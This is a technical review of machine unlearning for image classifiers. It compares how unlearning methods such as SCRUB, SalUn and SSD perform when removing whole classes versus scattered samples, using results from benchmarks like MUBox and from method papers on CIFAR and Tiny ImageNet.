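# Machine unlearning: removing samples from many classes compared with removing a whole class or part of one

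## The kinds of removal request and what counts as success

Machine unlearning means changing a trained model so that it behaves as though it had never seen some of its training data. The most common reason for doing this is privacy law. Article 17 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's data protection law, gives people the right to have an organisation erase their personal data. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together Europe's data protection authorities, reports in *Implementation of the right to erasure by controllers* (2026) that erasure is one of the data rights people exercise most often. A request must rest on one of six grounds, which include withdrawn consent and unlawful processing, and the law allows five exceptions. Developers also want to remove copyrighted, outdated or deliberately corrupted data.

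Deleting the records from storage is not enough. Shrishak (2025), in *Effective implementation of data subjects’ rights*, an expert report for the same board, distinguishes deleting the data from deleting its influence on the model. The influence is difficult to delete because training adjusts a model's parameters in many small steps, each of which starts from the result of all the earlier ones. CNIL's *Respect and facilitate the exercise of data subjects’ rights* (2024), guidance from the French data protection authority, calls the contribution of each piece of data diffuse and concludes that developers generally cannot identify the parameters that correspond to one person.

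Discarding the model and training a new one from scratch without the data certainly works. Graßhoff, Hansen and colleagues (2026), in *Models in the dark*, report wide agreement that full retraining complies best with the GDPR, and a dispute over whether a person can demand it. One side argues that Article 17 supports the demand because only retraining carries a proven guarantee. CNIL has taken the view that the cost can justify a refusal, and its guidance lets developers retrain periodically to answer several requests at once. The largest models are extremely expensive to retrain. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in 2024 that the hardware and energy cost of the final training run of a leading model had grown by a factor of 2.4 a year since 2016, and Poleg, in *The price of the frontier*, puts the most expensive runs in the hundreds of millions of dollars by July 2026. Unlearning methods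 aim for the same result at a fraction of the cost. Most research on how the choice of samples affects unlearning uses small image classifiers, which are affordable to retrain, so researchers can use a retrained model as the ideal and measure how much the result of a cheaper method differs from it.

Let $D$ be the training set of samples $(x_i, y_i)$, where $x_i$ is an image and $y_i$ is its class label. The forget set $D_f$ is the part of $D$ whose influence we want to remove, and the retain set $D_r = D \setminus D_f$ is the rest. A learning algorithm $A$ turns a dataset into a model, so the original model is $\theta_o = A(D)$ and the retrained model is $\theta_r = A(D_r)$. An unlearning procedure $U$ starts from the original model and produces $\theta_u = U(\theta_o, D, D_f)$, which should behave like $\theta_r$.

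Training involves chance, for instance in the order of the samples, so $A(D_r)$ is really a distribution over possible models. Li, Thuraisingham and Wei (2025), in *MUBox*, a benchmark of unlearning methods, call unlearning exact when $U$ yields the same distribution over parameters as retraining does. Approximate unlearning allows some slack. For small numbers $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$, and for any set $S$ of possible models, it requires

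$$\Pr[\theta_u \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[\theta_r \in S] + \delta,$$

so that no outcome is much likelier after unlearning than after retraining. Most methods for deep networks aim at approximate unlearning but come without a proof that they satisfy such a bound, which is why the field depends on experiments.

### Four requests on one dataset

CIFAR-10 is the standard test bed. It contains 60,000 colour images, each 32 pixels square, in ten classes such as automobile, frog and ship (Krizhevsky, *The CIFAR-10 dataset*). The training set has 50,000 images, 5,000 per class, and the test set has 1,000 per class. The table shows four ways to choose a forget set from the training images, with automobile as the target class for the first three.

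| Request | Forget set | Automobiles that stay | Other images that stay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole-class removal | All 5,000 automobiles | None | 45,000 |
| Part-of-class removal | A random half of the automobiles (2,500) | 2,500, of every kind | 45,000 |
| Subclass removal | Every SUV among the automobiles | Sedans and other cars | 45,000 |
| Scattered removal | 5,000 images at random from all classes | About 4,500, of every kind | About 40,500 |

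Whole-class and scattered removal take out the same number of images here, so any difference in difficulty must come from which images are removed. After whole-class removal, the retain set has no images labelled "automobile". After scattered removal, it still has thousands of images that closely resemble each missing image and share its label. Part-of-class removal resembles scattered removal in this way, although all the missing images come from a single class. Subclass removal lies in between, because the label remains in the retain set but the images most like the missing ones are gone.

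Experiments on subclasses usually use CIFAR-100, which groups 100 narrow classes into 20 broad ones, because CIFAR-10 has no separate labels for subclasses such as SUVs and sedans. The broad class "fish" contains aquarium fish, flatfish, rays, sharks and trout, with 500 training images of each. A researcher can train a model on the 20 broad labels and then remove the sharks, which leaves 2,000 training images of other fish. *Towards Natural Machine Unlearning* (He, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses this example. Papers also call scattered removal "random-subset", "instance-wise" or "random" forgetting, and *Erase at the Core* (2026) uses "sample-wise" forgetting for any removal of individual data points.

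Real requests can take any of these forms. In some face recognition systems each person is a class, as Shrishak notes, so one person's request amounts to removing a whole class. In a classifier of everyday objects, one person's photographs may belong to many classes, so their request is closer to scattered removal. A batch of requests from unrelated people is closer still, but Shrishak points to evidence that deletion requests are more likely for some classes than others, so a real batch may not be a uniform random sample.

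Geometry gives a reason to expect the requests to behave differently. A classifier first converts an image into a list of numbers, its features, and then assigns a label from those features. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Signal-Guided Optimization for Machine Unlearning*, observe that the images of one class form a tight cluster with clear boundaries in feature space, while a scattered forget set lies among similar retained images. The usual word for this overlap between forget set and retain set is entanglement.

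### Families of method

The simplest approach is to fine-tune the original model on the retain set alone. This relies on the tendency of neural networks to lose accuracy on data they are no longer trained on, rather than directly training the model to perform worse on the forget set.

Gradient ascent adjusts the model's parameters to raise the loss on the forget set, reversing ordinary training, which lowers the loss, a number that measures the model's error. The usual loss has no upper limit, so someone has to decide when to stop, and many methods add ordinary training on the retain set to limit the damage.

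In random relabelling, the developer gives each forget sample a wrong or random label and trains the model on these labels. Amnesiac, an early method of this kind, mixes the relabelled samples with the retain set. *On the importance of multiple training seeds for evaluating machine unlearning* (2025) removes a class in a typical way, drawing labels uniformly from the remaining classes and training jointly for three passes. SalUn works the same way but changes only the parameters that matter most to the forget set, which it selects using the gradients of the loss.

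Teacher-student methods train the model (the student) to imitate or avoid the outputs of another model (the teacher). BadTeacher uses two teachers, the original model for retained samples and a randomly initialised network for forget samples. SCRUB uses only the original model as teacher and trains the student to stay close to it on the retain set and diverge from it on the forget set.

Dampening methods edit the parameters without further training. Selective Synaptic Dampening (SSD) estimates how important each parameter is to the forget set and to the training data as a whole, then shrinks those that are disproportionately important to the forget set. One setting controls how many parameters it selects and another how strongly it shrinks them. Fisher forgetting, an older method, uses a similar estimate to add noise to the parameters.

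### Measures, and the right value for forget accuracy

Almost every experiment measures three accuracies. Retain accuracy is the share of the retain set that a model classifies correctly, forget accuracy is the same share for the forget set, and test accuracy is the share for unseen test images. Utility means retain and test accuracy compared with those of the retrained model, because training on less data can itself lower accuracy. Test accuracy needs adjusting when a whole class is removed. For example, a tenth of the CIFAR-10 test images are automobiles, and a model that never predicts "automobile" gets them all wrong, so its accuracy on the full test set cannot exceed 90% even after perfect unlearning. *Erase at the Core* avoids this problem by separating test images of removed classes from those of retained classes.

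Forget accuracy needs more care. The useful quantity is the forget gap,

$$\text{forget gap} = \text{Acc}(\theta_u; D_f) - \text{Acc}(\theta_r; D_f),$$

the unlearned model's forget accuracy minus the retrained model's. A positive gap is a sign that influence remains. A negative gap is what He and colleagues call over-forgetting: the model does worse on the forget set than a model trained without it. Readers of the literature have to check definitions here, since *MUBox* uses "forgetting accuracy" for a difference from the retrained model, while *On the importance of multiple training seeds* computes forget accuracy on test images of the removed class.

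For whole-class removal, the target accuracy on the removed samples (the forget accuracy) is zero. A model retrained on nine of CIFAR-10's ten classes has no example with the label "automobile", so it does not predict that label. *Synthetic Forgetting without Access* (2025) treats zero as the ideal for removed classes. In scattered removal, a score of zero would be a gross failure, because the model would have learned to misclassify ordinary cars and frogs. The retrained model still has about 4,500 automobiles in its training data, and it classifies the missing ones about as well as it classifies test images. This can be proved for samples chosen at random. Li and colleagues' network in *MUBox* reaches 93.24% on CIFAR-10's test images. If a retrained copy does about as well, the correct forget accuracy for scattered removal is about 93%.

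The forget gap before unlearning also depends on the kind of request. A network of this kind usually classifies nearly all its training images correctly, so the gap starts close to 100 points for a whole class but at only about 7 points for a scattered set. A small forget gap is therefore weak evidence of success in scattered removal, because a model that has unlearned nothing already has one.

For part-of-class removal, the target is near the retrained model's test accuracy on that class. For subclass removal, it depends on how well a network trained on sedans recognises SUVs, and the only way to find out is to retrain. *Evaluating the Defense Potential of Machine Unlearning against Membership Inference Attacks* (2025) defines the target too loosely to separate these cases. It sets the target at the accuracy of a model trained without the data, then describes this as either random guessing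 or normal accuracy on unseen data. On CIFAR-10, those are 10% and roughly 93%, and neither is right for a removed class.

Accuracy is a poor measure of forgetting for scattered samples, so researchers also use a membership inference attack, which infers from a model's outputs whether a sample was in its training data. This works because models tend to be more confident on training samples than on new ones. *MUBox* builds attacks on five signals, including the model's confidence in the correct class and the spread of its predicted probabilities, and reports the share of the forget set that the attack labels as unseen. Other papers report the attack's success rate, which should fall to 50%, the same as random guessing.

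Here too the retrained model is the safest reference. An attack that treats every correct prediction as a sign of membership labels all images of a successfully removed class as unseen, but it labels most scattered images as training data even when it runs on the retrained model. Shrishak also objects that a well-built model may resist such attacks before any unlearning, in which case a failed attack does not show that unlearning worked.

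Some studies compare whole predictions. *Statistical Roughness-Informed Machine Unlearning* (2026) measures the average Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of difference between probability distributions, from the retrained model's predictions on the forget set to the unlearned model's. *MUBox* also records the distance between the two models' parameters, which is harder to interpret because retraining twice on the same data can produce different parameters. All of these measures except parameter distance use only the model's outputs. *An Illusion of Unlearning?* (2026) classes output accuracy and membership inference as tests of "shallow" unlearning and examines whether the supposedly lost information can still be recovered from the network's internal features.

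### Three meanings of "harder"

He and colleagues call scattered removal more challenging than whole-class or subclass removal, because the forget samples are unconnected to one another and intertwined with the retain set. Li and colleagues' *MUBox* places both scattered and whole-class removal among the simplest scenarios. These rankings are of little use without a definite meaning for "harder". *MUBox* requires a practical method to preserve the model's performance, erase the influence of the forget set and be more efficient than retraining, and these three conditions suggest what "harder" could mean.

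A request can be harder in the sense that unlearning loses more utility, meaning retain or test accuracy falls further below the retrained model's. An average may hide part of this loss. If a method removes half the automobile samples and accuracy drops on the other half, overall accuracy barely changes. The drop on the remaining automobiles is called collateral forgetting if retraining would not have caused it, as is any such damage to data outside the forget set.

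A request can also be harder in the sense that unlearning removes less of the forget set's influence. Even if accuracy is intact, a positive forget gap, a successful membership attack or a large divergence from the retrained model's predictions shows that the forget set still affects the model.

Lastly, one request can need more computation than another for the same result. Researchers measure this as running time relative to retraining, and sometimes also report the extra memory used. For example, an exact method called SISA divides the training data into shards, trains a separate model on each and combines their predictions, so a deletion requires retraining only the models whose shards held the data. Shrishak suggests placing the data most likely to attract deletion requests in one shard. With ten random shards, deleting 5,000 scattered images would almost certainly require retraining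 all ten models, which would remove nearly all of the saving.

A method's settings can affect which of these forms the difficulty takes. Leaving the model untouched preserves all its utility and requires no computation, but removes no influence. Stronger gradient ascent lowers forget accuracy and, past some point, retain accuracy too. Any extra difficulty in removing samples from many classes will appear as remaining influence if a researcher tunes each method to protect accuracy, and as lost utility if the researcher tunes for complete removal.

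## A benchmark that runs the requests side by side

*MUBox* tests the same 23 unlearning methods in six scenarios, including part-of-class, scattered and whole-class removal. Two of the others remove the images with the lowest or the highest loss. On CIFAR-10, Li and colleagues train a ResNet-18, a standard image classifier with 18 layers and about 11 million parameters. They then remove 1,000 of the 5,000 airplane images (class 0), a total of 1,000 images from all ten classes, or all 5,000 airplane images. Part-of-class and scattered removal therefore differ only in where the images come from, while whole-class removal takes out five times as many.

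Li and colleagues conclude that scattered removal, from all classes, is "significantly more challenging". They report poorer forgetting than after part-of-class removal, but higher test and retain accuracy. The difficulty was therefore in removing the samples' influence, not in preserving accuracy. The conclusion is also in tension with the paper's ranking of scattered removal among the simplest scenarios.

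### How much of the forget gap each method closes

Raw forget accuracy is misleading across the three requests, because the target differs so much between them. A fairer figure is the share of the original forget gap that a method closes:

$$\text{share closed} = 1 - \frac{\text{forget gap after unlearning}}{\text{forget gap of the original model}}.$$

The share is 0% for a method that leaves forget accuracy unchanged and 100% for one that matches the retrained model. The table applies this formula to Li and colleagues' results for three methods, with the approximate remaining gap in percentage points in brackets. SCRUB is the teacher-student method and SalUn the relabelling method described earlier. First-order updates the parameters once, using gradients computed on the forget set, and the unlearning rate sets the size of the update.

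| Method | Part-of-class (1,000 airplanes) | Scattered (1,000 images) | Whole-class (5,000 airplanes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 0% (6.6) | 0% (9.9) | 0% (100) |
| SCRUB | 0% (6.6) | 0% (9.9) | 100% (0) |
| SalUn | 0% (6.6) | 14% (8.5) | 97% (3) |
| First-order | 38% (4.1) | 2% (9.7) | 94% (6) |

All three methods almost completely succeed at removing a whole class, but they mostly fail on scattered images and do little better on part of a class. SCRUB closes none of the gap in either of these last two cases, SalUn does slightly better on scattered images than on part of a class, and only First-order does clearly worse. For these methods, whether the label disappears altogether matters much more than whether the removed images come from one class or ten.

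The retain set probably explains this, because SCRUB and SalUn both train on retained images while they unlearn. After whole-class removal, no retained image has the label "airplane", so this training does nothing to preserve the model's ability to predict it. In the other two cases, thousands of airplane images remain, and training on them reinforces the features the model also uses to recognise the removed ones.

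First-order needs a different explanation, because it does distinguish between 1,000 airplanes and 1,000 scattered images. Li and colleagues set its unlearning rate to 0.04 for part-of-class removal and 0.08 for the other two requests. The scattered images therefore had the larger rate and still showed the smaller effect. One possible reason is that the gradients of images from different classes partly cancel. The simplest case is the output bias, a single number that the network adds to its score for a class. For one image, the gradient of the usual loss with respect to the bias of class $k$ is

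$$p_k - 1 \ \text{ if the image belongs to class } k, \qquad p_k \ \text{ if it does not},$$

where $p_k$ is the probability that the model gives to class $k$. The first expression is never positive and the second is never negative. With 1,000 airplanes, every image pushes the airplane bias in the same direction. With an even mixture of classes, the two kinds of term roughly balance, and the total is close to zero. If something similar happens in the rest of the network, a single step will change the model much more for a forget set from one class.

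PGU (projected-gradient unlearning), which restricts its updates to directions in parameter space that matter little to the retain set, seems to reverse the pattern. It closes 54% of the gap for scattered removal but only 15% for whole-class removal, based on a listed forget accuracy of 85.14%. The "correctness" column of the same table implies a forget accuracy of 91.62%, which would lower the whole-class share to about 8%. The order is the same with either figure, but only when the results are measured as shares of the gap. In percentage points, PGU lowers forget accuracy more for the airplanes (8 to 15) than for the scattered images (about 5). It still falls much further short on the airplanes because the whole-class gap is ten times as wide.

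The gaps are also so small that a few images can change the shares noticeably. With 1,000 images in the forget set, the 9.9-point gap for scattered removal is a net 99 images that the original model gets right and the retrained model gets wrong. SalUn's 14% is 14 images, First-order's 2% is two, and PGU's 54% is 53. The figure doesn't show whether the retrained model would also get those 53 images wrong, and a method could reach 100% by misclassifying 99 easily recognised images.

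The 9.9-point gap is larger than the roughly 7 points expected for a random sample, and chance in drawing 1,000 images adds a standard error of only about 0.8 points. The retrained model used as the reference may therefore have been somewhat less accurate than the original for reasons unrelated to the deletion, such as random variation between training runs. That would inflate the gap and make each method appear to fall further short of retraining. SCRUB would still close 0% of a smaller gap, because it left forget accuracy unchanged.

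### Why SSD loses accuracy

Most methods in *MUBox* keep their accuracy when the removed images are scattered across classes. The most striking exception is the dampening method SSD, whose test accuracy is 82.37% when the images come from one class and 50.14% when they come from all ten.

Even the higher figure reflects serious damage. A model that lost only the airplanes would score about 84% on the test set, nine tenths of the original 93.24%. The retain accuracy confirms that this is roughly what happened in part-of-class removal, where the request was to remove 1,000 airplanes and keep the other 4,000. A model that misclassified all 4,000 and got every other retained image right would have a retain accuracy of 45,000/49,000, or 91.8%, and SSD's is 91.33%. SSD erased the entire class when asked to remove a fifth of it, which is easy to miss because its overall retain accuracy is above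 90%.

Foster, Schoepf and Brintrup (2023), in *Fast Machine Unlearning Without Retraining Through Selective Synaptic Dampening*, introduced the method. They measure the importance of parameter $\theta_i$ to a set of images $S$ by the average squared gradient of the loss $\mathcal{L}$,

$$I_i(S) = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{(x,y)\in S}\left(\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(x,y)}{\partial \theta_i}\right)^2,$$

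which is the corresponding diagonal entry of the Fisher information matrix. SSD computes this once for the full training set $D$ and once for the forget set $D_f$. It selects a parameter if

$$I_i(D_f) > \alpha\, I_i(D),$$

and multiplies each selected parameter by

$$\beta = \min\left(\lambda\,\frac{I_i(D)}{I_i(D_f)},\ 1\right).$$

Foster and colleagues use a selection threshold of $\alpha = 10$ and a dampening setting of $\lambda = 1$ for all their ResNet-18 experiments on the CIFAR datasets. With these values, a parameter that SSD selects is more than ten times as important to the forget set as to the training set, so $\beta$ is below 0.1 and the parameter loses over 90% of its value. With changes this large, SSD preserves accuracy only if it selects few parameters. When Foster and colleagues removed the class "rocket" from a CIFAR-100 model, SSD changed 1.7% of the parameters.

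The same threshold does not have the same meaning for forget sets of different sizes. The forget set is part of the training set, so the importance over all $n$ training images includes the contribution of the $n_f$ forget images:

$$I_i(D) = \frac{n_f}{n} I_i(D_f) + \left(1-\frac{n_f}{n}\right) I_i(D_r) \ \ge\ \frac{n_f}{n} I_i(D_f).$$

The ratio that SSD compares with $\alpha$ therefore cannot exceed $n/n_f$. For 1,000 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 images, the limit is 50. For a whole class of 5,000 images, it is 10, so a threshold of 10 would select nothing. Foster and colleagues did not run into this limit because they tested whole-class removal on datasets with smaller classes.

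Their code also departs from the formula. *On the importance of multiple training seeds for evaluating machine unlearning* reports that the published version averages the gradients over each batch of images before squaring them, which biases the importance scores. The bias probably depends on the kind of request. Images of one class tend to have similar gradients, so their average stays large, while the gradients in a mixed batch partly cancel. The importance scores for a forget set from one class will then be far higher than those for the full training set, and their ratio can exceed $n/n_f$. In a scattered forget set, the gradients cancel as they do in the training set, which should keep the ratio near 1.

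An experiment in *On the importance of multiple training seeds for evaluating machine unlearning* fits this account. It uses a corrected version of SSD that squares each gradient before averaging but keeps the old settings. For whole-class removal, the standard deviation of forget accuracy across training runs rose from about a third of a point to about 21 points, as expected if the corrected scores often selected too few parameters to erase the class.

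On this reasoning, SSD should damage a model badly when the forget set comes from one class and barely affect it when the images are scattered across many classes. Li and colleagues found this pattern on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes with 500 training images each. After SSD, the model's test accuracy was 54.88% for scattered removal, 10.28% for part-of-class removal and 8.84% for whole-class removal. The pattern is reversed on CIFAR-10, so scattering alone cannot explain why SSD fails.

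One hypothesis is that a few images with extreme gradients caused the CIFAR-10 collapse. A well-trained network fits most of its training images closely, so their gradients are nearly zero and the importance scores depend mainly on the few images it still fits poorly. If a random draw contains more than its share of these, the forget set's average may exceed the threshold for many parameters at once, including ones that every class relies on. *Potion* (2024), a study of removing deliberately corrupted data, offers some support. It traces SSD's damage to imperfect selection of parameters and reduces that damage by making the importance scores more robust to extreme values.

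The original SSD experiments are also consistent with the idea. Foster and colleagues used SSD to remove 100 random CIFAR-10 images at a time from a model, which lowered its retain accuracy from 90.71% to an average of 88.68%, with a standard deviation of 3.36 points. SSD should give nearly the same result each time for the same model and forget set, so most of that spread presumably comes from which images were drawn. The far larger collapse in *MUBox* counts against the hypothesis, because an average over 1,000 images should be less sensitive to a few extreme ones than an average over 100. Counting the parameters that SSD selects in each of the three cases would test the hypothesis directly.

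Foster and colleagues themselves point to a "significant overlap in parameter importance" for random subsets and leave the problem to future work. This overlap explains why SSD would struggle to find parameters specific to scattered images. It does not by itself explain a collapse, because parameters that matter equally to both sets fall below the threshold and stay unchanged.

*Parameter-tuning-free data entry error unlearning with adaptive selective synaptic dampening* (Schoepf, Foster and Brintrup, 2024) replaces SSD's fixed threshold and shows that the safe range of $\alpha$ changes with the request even when the images stay the same. Schoepf and colleagues removed the rocket images from a model in which rockets were a class of their own, and again from a model in which rockets were one kind of vehicle. Values of $\alpha$ from about 10 to 80 both preserved accuracy and defeated a membership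 attack in the first model, compared with about 5 to 25 in the second. A threshold of 10 is therefore at the edge of the safe range for whole-class removal, and for some classes it falls outside. When they used this threshold to remove the class "baby" from a CIFAR-100 model, retain accuracy fell from 76.38% to 44.05%, a drop as severe as the one in *MUBox*, even though the request contained no scattered images. Removing "lamp" in the same way lowered retain accuracy by only 0.3 points.

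Their adaptive version fixes the proportion of parameters to change and derives $\alpha$ from that. It selects the parameters whose relative importance lies above the percentile

$$p = 100 - \log\left(1 + 100\,\frac{|D_f|}{|D|}\right).$$

If the logarithm is natural, forgetting 2% of the data changes about 1.1% of the parameters, and forgetting 10% changes about 2.4%. Because the proportion depends only on the size of the forget set, an unlucky draw of samples can no longer cause changes throughout the network. Schoepf and colleagues report a retain accuracy of 76.10% after removing "baby" and 90.67% after removing random CIFAR-10 images, with a standard deviation of only 0.07 points.

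After adaptive SSD, however, the model still recognises the random images as well as before. Forget accuracy averages 95.30%, the same as in the original model, compared with 94.10% in the retrained model. The success rate of the membership attack falls only from 75.78% to 75.54%, compared with 74.22% for the retrained model. Adaptive SSD repairs SSD's utility but, like other methods, preserves accuracy on scattered removal without measurably forgetting the removed images.

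### How much the comparison can support

Part-of-class and scattered removal in *MUBox* involve equal numbers of images, so they are directly comparable. Whole-class removal on CIFAR-10 involves five times as many, so its easier forgetting could be partly due to size. The Tiny ImageNet experiments remove this difference, because a whole class and the scattered forget set each have 500 images. The methods that fail also vary between experiments. On Tiny ImageNet, SSD holds up on scattered images but collapses on a single class, while PGU's test accuracy falls to 8.12% on scattered images.

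*Representation Unlearning* (2026) also makes the two forget sets the same size on CIFAR-10, removing either one class or a random tenth of the training data, which is 5,000 images in both cases. It includes a "do nothing" baseline so that readers can tell whether a small forget gap is an achievement. The sizes differ on its other two datasets, where it removes five CIFAR-100 classes and ten Tiny ImageNet classes, in each case half as many images as in the random tenth.

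The choice of airplanes is another limitation. The retrained model recognises about 93% of the missing airplanes in part-of-class removal, and a class that is harder to recognise would start with a wider gap. The contrast between "baby" and "lamp" shows that the same method with the same setting can ruin a model or leave it almost intact, depending on the class. A result for a single class can therefore show that a failure is possible, but gives little evidence of how often it happens. *Representation Unlearning* has the same weakness for whole-class removal, since it removes the same class in every run and redraws only the random forget sets.

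Li and colleagues take most hyperparameters from the papers that introduced the methods. This is reasonable for comparing methods as published, but it favours the types of request on which the methods were tuned. For example, Foster and colleagues tuned SSD on only two tasks, each of which removed a coherent group of images, and used the resulting settings for random removal as well. Cadet, Borovykh and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Unlearn*, compared 18 methods from ten different initialisations and singled out MSG as performing strongly when its hyperparameters are right. In *MUBox*, MSG loses accuracy. The two benchmarks differ in other ways, but their disagreement suggests that a poor result may not be due to the request itself.

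Tuning every method for every request would be fairer to the methods but less realistic. For example, *UnAct* (2026) finds that SSD fails when it receives only a few images of the class it has to remove. To test whether a poorly matched threshold $\alpha$ causes this failure, the study chooses $\alpha$ separately for each size of forget set. This requires a retrained model each time, and a developer who had that model would not need to unlearn.

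The tables in *MUBox* also have no error bars, which matters more for some methods than for others. *On the importance of multiple training seeds for evaluating machine unlearning* trained 75 models for each dataset, from different random seeds, and ran each unlearning method ten times on every model. For whole-class removal on CIFAR-100 and its 20-class version, the variance of retain accuracy was about 0.2 under random relabelling (a standard deviation of less than half a point) and about 160 under the published version of SSD (a standard deviation of nearly 13 points). A few classes with very unstable results account for much of SSD's average. The study calculates that estimating SSD's retain accuracy to an interval two points wide would take nearly 500 trained models on average.

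If SSD varied as much on CIFAR-10, the difference between two independent runs would have a standard deviation of about 18 points. The 32-point difference between one-class and scattered removal would be less than two standard deviations, which is suggestive but not decisive. SCRUB's contrast between 0% and 100% of the gap is far too large for ordinary variation to produce.

Li and colleagues also vary the amount of data removed, from 2% to 20%. These percentages are of different totals, so they correspond to 100 to 1,000 airplanes for part-of-class removal and 1,000 to 10,000 images for scattered removal. At every matching percentage, the scattered forget set is ten times as large, so any difference between the two mixes the effects of scattering and size. Only the largest part-of-class set and the smallest scattered set are the same size, at 1,000 images each, and the main comparison already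 uses those sizes.

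## Method papers that test both whole-class and scattered removal

*MUBox* took most of its settings from earlier papers, so poor tuning may explain some of the failures it reported. Researchers who propose a new method usually tune it and the competing methods for their own tests. Several of them have tested both whole-class and scattered removal.

In *CoUn*, Khalil, Setayesh and Li (2025) removed two forget sets of equal size from a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10: a random tenth of the training images, or all 5,000 truck images. They scored each method by its average gap, the mean absolute difference from the retrained model over retain accuracy, forget accuracy, test accuracy and the share of the forget set that a membership attack labels as unseen. For the trucks, fine-tuning on the retain set had an average gap of 0.04 points, the largest gap among the six methods they tested on this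 request. For the scattered images, fine-tuning had a gap of 0.65 points and the best method had a gap of 0.25.

The forget gap is small, since the original model classifies all its training images correctly and the retrained model gets 95.19% of the scattered forget set right. Fine-tuning ends at 96.24%, which closes 78% of the gap and leaves about 52 too many images classified correctly. SCRUB, which closed none of the gap in *MUBox*, closes 82% here. Khalil and colleagues tuned each method and ran the unlearning for 50 passes through the data, compared with 182 for the original training. Fine-tuning used 23% of the computation of retraining for the scattered images and 22% for the trucks, but it fully forgot only the trucks. SSD left forget accuracy at 99.98% and did not harm test accuracy, as one would expect if it finds few parameters specific to a scattered set.

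The shortfall grows on harder tasks. After scattered removal on CIFAR-100, fine-tuning leaves forget accuracy 7.9 points too high with a ResNet-18 and 27.9 points too high with a vision transformer. Khalil and colleagues report whole-class removal only for CIFAR-10, so there are no whole-class results to compare with these larger gaps.

Khalil and colleagues base their own method, CoUn, on how retrained models classify the missing images. A model retrained without any trucks classifies 69% of them as automobiles and most of the rest as airplanes or ships. After scattered removal, the retrained model still classifies 97% of the missing trucks correctly. They conclude that each image to be forgotten should move towards the retained images it most resembles, which may belong to its own class.

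CoUn trains only on retained images. It makes two randomly cropped and flipped versions of each image in a batch of $N$, computes their features $z_n$ and $z'_n$ (scaled to length 1), and adds a contrastive loss to the usual one:

$$\ell(z_n) = -\log \frac{\exp(z_n \cdot z'_n/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} \exp(z_n \cdot z'_j/\tau)},$$

where $\tau$ is a constant. Lowering this loss pulls the two versions of an image together and pushes them away from every other image in the batch, including images of the same class. The class clusters loosen and start to overlap. Ordinary training on the labels holds the retained images in place, but nothing holds the forget images, so those that resemble another class can drift towards it.

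Without the contrastive loss, CoUn is identical to fine-tuning, so comparing the two isolates the effect of the loss. On scattered removal, the loss reduces fine-tuning's average gap by 62% on CIFAR-10, 59% on CIFAR-100 and 29% on Tiny ImageNet. Most of the CIFAR-10 improvement is in the membership attack, where the gap falls from 1.51 to 0.21 points, while the forget gap falls only from 1.05 to 0.69. But the loss also lowers test accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 76.75% to 72.88%, compared with 75.56% for the retrained model.

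### Five hundred images of one class, or of a hundred

In 2024, He and colleagues had already ranked scattered removal as the greatest challenge. Their whole-class and scattered experiments are unusually comparable because both use a ResNet-18, and a CIFAR-100 class and their smaller scattered forget set each contain 500 training images, or 1% of the data.

Their method, NatMU, is a response to a weakness of random relabelling. Teaching a model that an ordinary picture of a fox shows a lamp contradicts all the foxes in the retain set. NatMU gives the new label some support in the picture itself. For each forget image $x_f$, it picks four retained images $x_r$ from the classes that the original model considers most likely after the correct one. It then blends each of them with the forget image,

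$$x = m \circ x_f + (1-m) \circ x_r,$$

where $m$ sets the weight of the forget image at each pixel, and gives the blend the retained image's label. The model trains on these blends together with the retain set. It can get the label right by relying on the retained part of the picture, and it learns to ignore the other part.

The table shows each method's average gap from the retrained model across test accuracy, forget accuracy and the share of the forget set that a membership attack labels as training data. For whole classes, He and colleagues also include a second forget accuracy, measured on test images, in their average. The table omits it because it is usually zero for both the unlearned and the retrained model, and so makes the average gap smaller.

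| Method | Class "rocket" | Class "sea" | 500 scattered images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 2.9 | 5.8 | 7.4 |
| Amnesiac | 2.1 | 7.4 | 16.1 |
| BadTeacher | 6.9 | 14.7 | 18.0 |
| SalUn | 2.7 | 7.6 | 11.3 |
| NatMU | 1.1 | 1.4 | 4.7 |

Every method is furthest from retraining on the scattered images, and the order is the same for a third class. But results for the other two classes differ so much that BadTeacher or fine-tuning might well do worse on some untested class than on the scattered set.

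For all the methods except fine-tuning, nearly all of the gap in scattered removal comes from the attack results, because He and colleagues chose settings that bring forget accuracy close to the retrained model's. Amnesiac's forget accuracy is 75.68%, compared with 75.32% for the retrained model, but the attack labels only 7% of its forget images as training data, compared with 55% for the retrained model. Relabelling has lowered the model's confidence on these images so much that they stand out from ordinary unseen ones.

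Utility barely drops at this size. When the scattered set grows to 10% of CIFAR-100, test accuracy falls 3.1 points below the retrained model's under Amnesiac and 3.5 points under SalUn, but only 0.5 under NatMU. He et al. attribute the loss to the contradiction between random labels and retained images. They did not remove whole classes on that scale, so the size of the removed set could explain part of the loss.

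A developer without a retrained model cannot tune an unlearning method to match that model's forget accuracy, which is a much bigger problem for scattered samples than for a whole class. He and colleagues extended unlearning from 5 to 20 passes, changing nothing else. On the 500 scattered images, Amnesiac's forget accuracy fell to zero, about 75 points below the retrained model's, while NatMU's was 71.56%. For a whole class, forget accuracy should be zero, so the extra passes did not harm it. However, the membership inference attack labelled 79% of the rockets as training data under Amnesiac, compared with 15% under retraining. Settings also transfer badly between scattered sets of different sizes. Amnesiac's best settings for removing 10% of CIFAR-100 gave a forget accuracy of 29% when applied to 1%.

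Scattered removal is therefore difficult partly because the target forget accuracy is harder to hit. A method that keeps lowering forget accuracy will eventually reach the whole-class target of zero and cannot overshoot it, but for scattered images it has to stop at an intermediate value.

### Where the comparisons break down

Other papers test both requests but also change something else. *Signal-Guided Optimization* (Li and colleagues) removes 5,000 scattered images from CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, but for whole-class removal it uses a different network and removes one person from Lacuna-10, a set of photographs of ten people. *MeGU* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) removes whole classes of 500 images from CIFAR-100 but only 100 scattered images from CIFAR-10. The table below gives forget accuracy for fine-tuning, the only unlearning method that all five papers in the table test on both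 requests. The retrained model's forget accuracy is in brackets.

| Source | Whole class removed | Forget accuracy | Scattered images removed | Forget accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Khalil and colleagues | 5,000, CIFAR-10 | 0% (0%) | 5,000, CIFAR-10 | 96.2% (95.2%) |
| He and colleagues | 500, CIFAR-100 | 0% (0%) | 500, CIFAR-100 | 86.3% (75.3%) |
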